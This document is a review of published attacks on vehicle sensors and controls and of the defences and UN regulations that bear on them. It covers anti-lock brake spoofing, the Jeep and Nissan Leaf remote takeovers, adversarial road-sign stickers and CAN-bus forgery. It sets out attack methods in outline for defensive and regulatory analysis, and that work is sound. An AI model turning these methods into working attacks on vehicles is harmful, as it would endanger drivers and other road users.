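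Electromagnetic interference needs no connection to the car. A strong radio field induces a voltage in a wire, which the electronics may read as a signal. The attacker must be close to the car and overcome any shielding, so transmitter power limits the attack. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) lists earlier attacks of this kind on cameras and inertial units, and *ReThink* (2024) examines the threat to power inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current. Neither paper tested a car's steering or brakes, so the evidence for these attacks is much weaker than for attacks through the network.

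### Different attacks on the same small vehicle

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) compared several attacks on small research vehicles in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*. Each vehicle had a camera that delivered 30 images a second, a neural network that picked a point on the road to aim for, and a simple controller that steered towards it. They ran each attack ten times, at speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second. Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack.

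Some attacks altered the camera image, either by adding small changes calculated to mislead the network or by substituting a synthetic road. A projector cast false lane lines on the track. Other attacks replaced the network's aim point before it reached the motor controller, or delayed and discarded images.

The table gives the average results. Steering deviation is the difference from the average steering value without an attack, in the controller's own units.

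| Attack | Steering deviation | Increase in processing time | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Image altered in one calculation | 0.27 | 24% | 21% |
| Image altered in ten calculations | 0.42 | 3,360% | 69% |
| Synthetic image | 0.34 | 9% | 1% |
| Projected lane lines | 0.27 | −7% | −4% |
| Changed commands | 0.72 | 2% | 0.3% |
| Delayed images | 0.07 | 1,317% | 75% |
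| Discarded images | 0.08 | 25% | 75% |

Changing commands caused the largest average deviation, but the results varied widely between runs (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 1.22), and this was the only attack in the table whose deviation was not statistically significant. The average is also a poor guide to which kind of attack is stronger, because an attacker who overwrites the aim point chooses how large the deviation will be.

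The ten-step image attack severely slowed the car's computer because the attack's calculations ran on it. An attacker who prepared the images elsewhere would avoid the slowdown. The slowdown probably explains little of the steering deviation, since discarding images reduced the frame rate even more but hardly affected the steering.

Changed commands and projected lines left the computing load almost normal, so a monitor that measures only the load would miss both. A component beside the motors could catch the changed commands by comparing them with the network's output. It wouldn't catch the projected lines, because the resulting commands would match that output. Nguyen and colleagues proposed several checks of this kind but tested none.

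The delay results are the least likely to hold at road speed. A 75 per cent drop in the image rate leaves about 7.5 images a second. Between images, the vehicle moves 13 to 27 centimetres at 1 to 2 metres per second, but a car at 60 kilometres per hour moves 2.2 metres. The same steering angle also gives a car about 70 times as much sideways acceleration at 60 kilometres per hour as at 2 metres per second.

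The test vehicle's wheels let it move in any direction, so it doesn't turn the way a car does. Above 3 metres per second, the vehicle became unstable enough to obscure the effects of the attacks. The researchers didn't measure how far it left its path or whether it would have hit anything. The experiment is useful for recognising attacks by their side effects, but its results can't be used to predict how a road car would behave.

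The survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) argues that corrupted commands are especially dangerous because they take effect immediately, whereas filtering may reduce the effect of a false sensor reading. This is plausible for an attack that causes a crash within a second, but less so for a sustained steering bias, which the hatchback's controller could counter.

### False wheel speeds in anti-lock brakes

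*Noninvasive Spoofing Attacks For Anti-lock Braking Systems* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2013) showed that an attacker could control braking without touching the car's software. A toothed ring turns with each wheel, and a magnetic sensor counts the teeth as they pass. The researchers placed a thin electromagnetic device in the few-millimetre gap between the ring and the sensor.

In the simpler version, the device added its own magnetic field to the real one, which corrupted the speed reading but didn't let the attacker choose it. In the more advanced version, the device measured and cancelled the real field before adding a false one, and the sensor reported almost exactly the speed the attacker wanted.

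The test used real car sensors on a laboratory bench, with a motor in place of the wheel. The published plots cover wheel speeds up to 140 revolutions a minute, or about 17 kilometres per hour for an ordinary car wheel. A simulation showed the effect on a whole car. As the simulated driver braked on ice, the attack made the right rear wheel appear to have stopped, so the anti-lock system released that wheel's brake. The other three wheels slowed down, and the car slid off the road.

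The attacker has to get underneath the car beforehand, but battery life is hardly a constraint. The device could attack for about three hours on one charge, which is enough for roughly 2,000 five-second attacks.

### The Jeep demonstration and recall

Researchers had been injecting commands into car networks since 2010, but critics objected that an attacker would need close physical access. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) answered this objection by gaining access to an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee through its internet-connected entertainment system. Fortune (2015) reported that they were miles away while the car was on a highway.

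Their control was wide but incomplete. The CERT Coordination Center, in *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), summarises what they could do:

- They disabled the transmission, and the driver had to stop and restart the car to recover.
- At lower speeds, they could shut off the engine, apply the brakes abruptly or disable them.
- They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

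NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, received the researchers' report on 20 July 2015, and Fiat Chrysler filed a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles three days later. According to NHTSA's *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities* (2015), owners received a software update on a USB drive, and the mobile operator closed the open connection. Fiat Chrysler said it had not determined that the vulnerability was a safety defect, but NHTSA disagreed. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) shows that the company had fixed 80 per cent of the recalled vehicles by July 2016.

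In 2016, Miller and Valasek demonstrated a more dangerous attack on the same Jeep, which had previously rejected sharp steering and braking commands above 5 miles per hour (8 kilometres per hour). *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method* (Fowler, 2016) describes how they worked out why the car rejected these commands and found a way round the restriction. They could then turn the wheel sharply at speed and make the car accelerate or brake hard. One turn put the car in a ditch. Fiat Chrysler argued that its earlier fixes would have prevented anyone from doing this remotely, which the researchers disputed.

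### Results on production cars from 2025

A decade later, researchers from the security company PCAutomotive gained control of the steering of a 2020 Nissan Leaf. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reports that they entered through the entertainment system's Bluetooth connection and then used the mobile network to keep control. *Hackers Manage To Take Control of Nissan Leaf's Steering Remotely* (Glon, 2025) describes a demonstration in which one researcher used a laptop to jerk the steering wheel while two others rode in the moving car. Neither report gives the car's speed or the steering angle, and neither lists the brakes or throttle among the functions the researchers controlled.

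*A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) tested the throttle on a 2011 Chevrolet Traverse. Injected messages stopped the car from accelerating at every speed tested, up to 35 miles per hour (56 kilometres per hour), the highest speed the researchers considered safe on their route. After a brief lag, the engine revved without driving the car forward. Steering and brakes kept working, so the car could coast to a stop.

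The Jeep and Leaf results show that an attacker can reach the steering through an entertainment system. All three cars had a human driver, so the demonstrations didn't measure how an automated driver would respond.

### Keeping false messages off the network

Message authentication makes it hard to forge a command. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message and a counter, and the receiver rejects any message with the wrong code. The counter stops an attacker from replaying an old message.

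The code and the counter must share the message's limited space with the data. If the code takes three of the eight bytes and the counter takes one, half the message is left for data. A random guess at the code then succeeds about once in 17 million attempts. At 100 attempts a second, the attacker would need almost two days on average to get one false command accepted, and the next genuine command would soon replace it. Longer codes may need extra messages, which load the network.

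Checking every code also burdens small computers. Serag and colleagues describe designs in which a central monitor checks the codes instead and destroys a false message before the other computers accept it. They conclude that CAN is easier to secure than is commonly thought, and that switching to newer networks would not remove most of its problems.

Authentication doesn't help if the attacker controls a computer that has the right key. It also doesn't correct a false sensor reading or keep the network available when an attacker floods it. Serag and colleagues found that defences are weakest against blocking attacks. Of 107 papers that propose defences, only 5 focus mainly on availability, while 88 focus on protecting messages from falsification.

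Network separation limits which computers can send commands. After the Jeep demonstration, the CERT Coordination Center advised manufacturers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment, diagnostic and remote connections, or to limit access carefully. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes a representative design in which a gateway sits between the mobile connection and the networks for driving and comfort functions. The gateway authenticates safety-relevant messages with keys that are unique to each car and stored in a protected part of the gateway's chip. This makes the gateway a valuable target. The chip's supplier gives no assurance that the check on the gateway's software would withstand deliberately induced hardware faults.

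*CAN Disabler* (2026) adds another barrier inside each computer's network controller. The barrier inspects outgoing messages and is designed to block unauthorised ones even after an attacker has rewritten the computer's program. On a programmable chip, it took up about 13 per cent of the test system's logic and added a short delay before each transmission, which the paper describes as acceptable. A hijacked steering controller could presumably still falsify the messages it is authorised to send.

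### Detectors that work on one car and fail on another

Intrusion detectors look for unusual traffic instead of blocking it in advance. Koltai and colleagues tested five detectors on seven public datasets and scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent.

One detector scored 89 per cent on a Renault Clio but 30 per cent on an Opel Astra under identical attacks. On the Astra, it separated normal from attacked traffic no better than chance. Each method did well on the data its developers had used, so a high score in the original paper is weak evidence that the method will work on another car.

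Results also depended on the type of attack. The researchers reported scores by attack type for three of the detectors, and the best of these scored 94 per cent against floods of messages and 90 per cent against targeted injection, but only 3 per cent against replayed messages. None of the three exceeded 51 per cent on replay or 14 per cent on suspension, in which a computer's messages stop. These attackers didn't adapt to the detectors, and an attacker who knew a detector's design would probably do better.

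*SecCAN* (2025) describes a detector that runs inside the network controller and checks each message while it is still arriving, so the check adds no delay even at the highest data rate. A car could then reject a false command before acting on it, provided the detector recognises the command as false.

### Checking commands beside the actuator

An independent command check tests whether a command is reasonable for the car's speed and situation, without needing to identify the sender. The Jeep's low-speed restriction worked this way. At 8 kilometres per hour, turning the hatchback's wheels by 30 degrees produces only about 1 metre per second squared of sideways acceleration, so allowing it for parking poses little danger. At 60 kilometres per hour, the same turn would require 55 metres per second squared, several times what tyres can provide, and the car would skid.

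The limit is harder to set at higher speeds. Taking a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 60 kilometres per hour requires a lateral acceleration of 2.8 metres per second squared, so the check has to allow about 3, which is a steering angle of 1.8 degrees on the hatchback. On a straight road, an attacker who holds the car at that limit can move it 0.85 metres sideways in about 0.75 seconds. Zhou and colleagues exploited this weakness of fixed limits in their openpilot simulations. A tighter check would need data on the road's path.

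The check also needs a speed reading that the attacker can't falsify. In the small-platform hardware experiments, built-in limits made the vehicle fall back to cautious driving in 1.8 per cent of trials, when the attacker changed the output by more than half. The ten runs used for the main results can't produce such a percentage, so it must come from a larger set of trials. It also doesn't show how many dangerous commands the limits missed.

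Redundant actuators, such as two steering motors or separate brake circuits, protect against an attacker only if they don't all follow the same corrupted command. None of these hardware experiments tested redundant actuators. An attacker who controls one of two equal steering motors has half the combined steering range, which is about the level at which even a perfect defender must eventually fail under Trodden and colleagues' theorem. An attacker who controls one of three has a third of the range, which leaves a good controller some margin to compensate. Extra actuators can also create new targets, such as the wheel motors in Shaaban and colleagues' simulated attack.

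### What limits an attacker inside the software

A hijacked computer runs on the car's own power. It doesn't overheat like the laser in the lidar experiments, and it doesn't move out of range of the car. A limit on attack energy is therefore physically justified for this attacker only if something in the car enforces it.

If the command check limits steering to 1.8 degrees and the car receives 20 commands a second, an attacker on a straight road can use an attack energy of 130 every two seconds, about 320 times the 0.4 allowed in the earlier example. A fixed limit that held the attacker to 0.4 would restrict steering to 0.1 degrees, too little to drive round a bend.

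A manufacturer could instead add up the squared difference between each command and the one a separate, trusted controller would have issued, and take control away once the total gets too high. This would enforce the energy budget that theorists assume for the attacker. It would require a second controller with sensors the attacker can't reach, and a threshold high enough to allow for ordinary differences between the two controllers' commands.

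## What production vehicles, incidents and rules show

Evidence about cars on sale comes from researchers' tests, records of interference on public roads, and the rules manufacturers have to meet. A test can prove that an attack works on one model. Incident records are harder to use because they include only attacks that someone noticed. The UN's cyber-security rule for vehicles doesn't require a trusted second controller to enforce an energy budget, though a carmaker could use one.

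### Altered signs on four commercial cars

Many current cars read road signs with a camera and show them to the driver. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether stickers could hide signs from four popular cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers to fool two public object detectors and then tested them against the cars.

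Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits (one did both), so there were five functions to attack. The researchers combined these with three published attack methods and two detectors to design the attacks against, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

| Attack method | Success against unfamiliar research networks, as first published | Successful runs against the cars |
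|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |

Two combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 always failed. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, but no sticker hid the speed-limit sign from that car. The method with the best published record failed on every car, so success against research networks was a poor predictor of success against these products.

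Three runs per combination is very few, because an attack that worked 60 per cent of the time would still fail all three in about one case in 16. The cars also drove at only 5 miles per hour (8 kilometres per hour), on a rooftop car park in bright sun. A car at that speed takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, against 3 seconds at 60 kilometres per hour. The camera therefore had many more chances to see the sign than it would on a road, which may have made the attacks look weaker than they are.

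Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the tests covered one model from each of four brands.

Earlier demonstrations each used a single car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. In the same year, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab stuck a few small markers on a road, and a Tesla using Autopilot steered towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that a driver could override Autopilot at any time. Both results are dated, since they concern software from 2019 or earlier.

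### Cars that remember signs

Three of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept a sign in memory until they had passed it, which was an unexpected defence. Ordinary tracking software drops an object after about three seconds. The researchers showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. The three cars still registered the sign every time.

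Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. As with the stop sign in view for 60 images, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed every time, but a false sign needs only one success. If the car has $n$ chances to detect the false sign, and the attack works on each with independent probability $p$, then

$$ P(\text{false sign registers}) = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $p = 0.5$ and five chances, the attacker hides a real sign 3 per cent of the time but makes a false one register 97 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues rescored published hiding attacks to account for memory, some with reported success rates of 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even though the attacker had full access to the target network.

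They suggest that memory may be a major reason so few stickers worked, but the four cars don't fit that explanation very well. All six stop-sign stickers failed against the only car without memory, and both successes were against a car with memory. Differences between the cars' networks must matter too.

An attacker who can attack only a limited number of steps does better with false signs, because after one success the car keeps the error without further attack. If these cars treat a false sign as they treated the real ones, a poster shown for one second could still affect a car a minute later.

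All these tests measured what appeared on the driver's display. A driver watching the road would still see a stop sign with stickers on it, so the danger is greater in cars that respond to signs automatically.

### Telling an attack from a fault

An incident on the road counts as a perception or actuation attack only if somebody meant to interfere with the vehicle and the interference produced a false reading or changed a command. Several common kinds of incident meet only one of these conditions or neither.

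| Event | Aimed at the vehicle? | False reading or changed command? |
|---|---|---|
| Software or hardware fault | no | often |
| Satellite jamming aimed at someone else | no | possibly |
| Vandalism or obstruction | yes | usually not |
| Perception or actuation attack | yes | yes |

Satellite-navigation interference is the hardest to classify. A jammer meant to stop drones, or one that a lorry driver uses to hide from an employer's tracker, can also leave passing cars with a bad position or none at all, even though nobody is attacking them. Investigators would have to find the transmitter and establish what it was for.

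Obstructing a vehicle can work as well as deceiving its sensors. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The sensors correctly detected the cones, so the attack signal was zero and no limit on its energy would have restrained the protesters.

A fault can also resemble a large coordinated attack. On 29 February 2024, some lidars made by the Chinese company Hesai stopped working because their software didn't allow for leap years. Hesai's chief executive said that this was a programming error, not an attack, and that the company fixed it quickly, according to 段's *黃仁勳合作夥伴禾賽陷國安爭議！美方憂中國光達成下一個華為*, a Chinese-language summary of a CNBC report from July 2026. OECD's *Hesai Lidar Malfunction Disrupts US Autonomous Fleets Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an automatically written entry in an AI incident database, reports that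 the disruption lasted more than 24 hours and affected several US fleets.

The chief executive adds that cars usually carry cameras and radar as well, so losing one sensor doesn't directly endanger anyone. That may be true, but the fleets still lost a day, which would have satisfied an attacker who wanted to take vehicles out of service and didn't need a crash.

### What missing reports can show

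The database entry on the Hesai fault dates from July 2026, more than two years after the event, even though the manufacturer acknowledged the fault and it stopped whole fleets. A brief attack on one car is much easier to miss.

Suppose a share $q$ of attacks becomes public. The chance that none of $n$ attacks becomes public is then $(1-q)^n$. This chance is about 5 per cent for 28 attacks if one in ten becomes public, and for about 300 attacks if one in a hundred does. An empty public record therefore can't show that attacks don't happen, although it is good evidence against frequent attacks that cause obvious crashes.

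For stealthy attacks, $q$ may be close to zero. A car's log stores the readings its software received, so after a replay attack it would show normal driving, and investigators might blame the controller. They would need an independent record, such as another car's camera or a sensor the attacker hadn't reached.

Manufacturers report some attacks to officials that the public doesn't learn about. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a cyber-security rule from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires manufacturers to report new attacks at least once a year to the authority that approves their vehicles. The reporting clause doesn't require anyone to publish these reports.

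UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, defines an event as safety-critical only if a collision causes an injury needing medical attention or sets off an airbag or similar protection. An attack that made a car brake hard or leave its lane without hitting anything would not count.

### The review of Chinese lidar

The Hesai fault also adds to a dispute about where lidars come from. Gizmodo's *U.S. Government Lab Reportedly Probing Chinese Lidar Security Risks* relays a TechCrunch story, based on two unnamed sources, that the Idaho National Laboratory is testing Chinese lidars for security weaknesses. One or more companies in the electric and autonomous vehicle industry are reportedly paying for the work. The laboratory told TechCrunch it could not discuss the project. The story shows that there is concern about these lidars, but it contains no findings that would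 establish a vulnerability.

Cadena 3's *Un laboratorio del gobierno de EE.UU. investiga el lidar chino* adds that Rivian, General Motors, Ford and several other companies considering Chinese lidar said they didn't know about the review. It also quotes Omer Keilaf, head of Innoviz, an Israeli lidar maker that competes with the Chinese companies. He worries that somebody could disable large numbers of sensors or use them to send out data about their surroundings. Researchers have disabled single lidars with lasers, but nobody in the article explains how a mass shutdown would work.

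The leap-year fault shows that one software error can stop many lidars on the same day, but it does not show that an outsider could cause this on purpose. An attacker would need a way into the firmware, perhaps through an update. According to 段, researchers at Duke University have simulated malicious code inside a lidar that adds false obstacles or removes real ones.

Shared firmware can undermine any defence that assumes a limited number of compromised sensors. The interval method, for example, tolerated one false sensor out of three, but if two of the three run the same firmware, an attacker can use a single flaw to falsify both. Hesai says it supplies about a third of the world's automotive lidars, so one flaw in its firmware could also affect several car brands.

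Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Cosponsors the SAFE LiDAR Act* (2026) describes a US bill to ban lidar from companies based in or controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A ban would remove one possible route for an attacker, but lidars from other countries can have firmware errors too, and a roadside laser works regardless of who made the sensor. Much of the political argument is about spying. *Mapping a Trade Tool Kit for National and Economic Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the fears about data collection "likely exaggerated".

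### What UN Regulation 155 requires

Regulation 155 is the main international rule on vehicle cyber security. Supplement 3, in force since 10 January 2025, brought in the current text. The rule works through approval before sale and supervision afterwards:

1. The manufacturer sets up a management system for cyber security. An authority audits it and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years.
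2. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer carries out an exhaustive risk assessment, adds proportionate protection and tests whether it works.
3. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protective measures on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the assessment, protection or testing is inadequate.
4. After approval, the manufacturer monitors vehicles for attacks, responds within a "reasonable timeframe" and reports to the authority.

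In the European Union, the rule has applied to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, with later dates for small production runs, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority. The United States doesn't belong to the agreement behind the rule.

An annex lists threats that every risk assessment must consider, with measures against them. The measures differ a good deal in strength.

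| Threat in the annex | Measure |
|---|---|
| False satellite-positioning messages or messages from other vehicles | the vehicle must verify that messages are genuine |
| Malicious messages on the internal network | manufacturers should consider ways to detect them |
| Flooding of the internal network | the vehicle must be able to detect this and recover |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | security controls on systems with remote access |
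| Falsified driving data, such as speed or direction | access control; comparing sources could also help |

The satellite requirement is hard to meet because ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no signature that a receiver could check. Controls on remote access don't protect a lidar from a laser pointed at it, because the attack doesn't require logging in to the vehicle. The annex doesn't mention altered road signs, but manufacturers must also assess any other relevant risk.

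Regulation 155 does not set a numeric attack budget. It doesn't specify how large a false lane offset a car must withstand, for how long, or how far the car may move in response. Two manufacturers could therefore both gain approval after testing against attackers of very different strength. A UN working group was still reviewing proposed amendments in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. They concern vehicles built in several stages, separate approval of components and the division of work between authorities.

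The industry standard ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, comes closer to describing an attacker's resources. The Vehicle Certification Agency says that the regulation's requirements map closely onto the standard. One of the standard's methods rates how feasible an attack is from the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and opportunity required. A rating such as "high" or "low" helps a manufacturer decide what to fix first, but it can't serve as $E$ or $b$ in a theorem because it puts no limit on the attack signal.

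The standard also covers agreements between carmakers and suppliers. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, so the rule affects a lidar maker indirectly, through the security requirements its customers pass on.

### Steering limits written for the driver

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment. UNECE's *Regulation No 79*, as amended to 2005, gave no general approval to steering controlled by signals from outside the car. This closed off one route for attackers, whether or not that was the rule's purpose. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 79* (2019), the English text of the 2018 version, allows several kinds of automated steering but requires that the driver can always override them. GlobalAutoRegs lists Supplement 7 to the 04 series of amendments, in force since 26 September 2025, as a recent update.

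Regulation 171, in force since 22 September 2024, covers systems that both steer and control speed while a driver supervises. The figures here are from its original version, which regulators have since been amending. While a car keeps its lane, its sideways acceleration normally may not exceed 3 metres per second squared. The jerk (the rate at which that acceleration changes) may not exceed 5 metres per second cubed, averaged over half a second. The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons.

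These limits exist for comfort and to keep the driver in control. In control theory, the limit on acceleration also counts as an attack budget because it caps the size of an attack at every step, though loosely. The table shows how quickly an attacker who stays within such a cap could use up the 0.85-metre margin on a straight road, and the tightest bend the car could still follow under that cap at 60 kilometres per hour.

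| Highest sideways acceleration | Time to move 0.85 m sideways | Tightest bend at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 0.75 seconds | 93 m |
| 1 m/s² | 1.3 seconds | 278 m |
| 0.27 m/s² | 2.5 seconds | 1,030 m |

The jerk limit gives the driver little extra time. If the acceleration builds up at a steady 5 metres per second cubed, the car reaches the edge of its lane after about 1.0 second. Because the rule averages jerk over half a second, it also permits a sudden jump in acceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, in which case the car reaches the edge in about 0.8 seconds.

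An attacker at the limit would move the car more than 7 metres sideways, or two full lanes, in the 2.5 seconds that Zhou and colleagues allowed for a driver to react. Keeping the car in its lane for that long would require a lateral acceleration cap of 0.27 metres per second squared, and a car limited to that could hardly leave a motorway. The driver may also not be holding the wheel, because the system's first request to do so can come after five seconds with hands off, or ten if the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

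Steering limits restrain an attacker only if the attack enters before the limits are applied. A false lane position passes through the driver-assistance software, so a limit in that software still applies. An attacker who changes the command between the software and the steering motor bypasses that limit unless a separate component enforces it there. Regulation 171 mentions limits on steering output as one way to keep the car controllable, but it leaves the design to the manufacturer.

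Its most useful provision against attacks requires the system's control actions, including those that result from failures, to stay controllable for a driver with a realistic reaction time, but sets no numerical limit. A tester could test this against a budgeted attacker by applying the worst permitted steering command without warning and measuring whether drivers recover in time. By the arithmetic above, a car that allowed the full 3 metres per second squared on a straight road would fail, but one that adjusted its limit to the bend ahead might pass, provided the attacker couldn't also falsify the map or the camera's view of the road.

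### Cars without a driver

A driverless car has nobody to react or to apply 50 newtons to the steering wheel. In March 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a 05 series of amendments to Regulation 79. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025), these amendments allow approval of automated vehicles without manual controls.

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted another regulation, number 185, for automated driving systems that perform the whole driving task. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety-relevant data, according to UN News (2026).

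Comparing an autonomous vehicle with a competent human driver could set a demanding standard if authorities apply it to attacks. A competent driver stops at a stop sign with stickers on it and doesn't brake for a wall that exists only in a lidar's data. But no human senses the road by lidar or satellite, so the comparison doesn't set a limit on how much false data from those sensors a car should tolerate. A manufacturer could fill this gap in its safety case by stating a budget for each channel, the largest deviation the car may make under that budget, and the tests or proofs that support the claim. An authority could then check the claim and compare it with those of other manufacturers.
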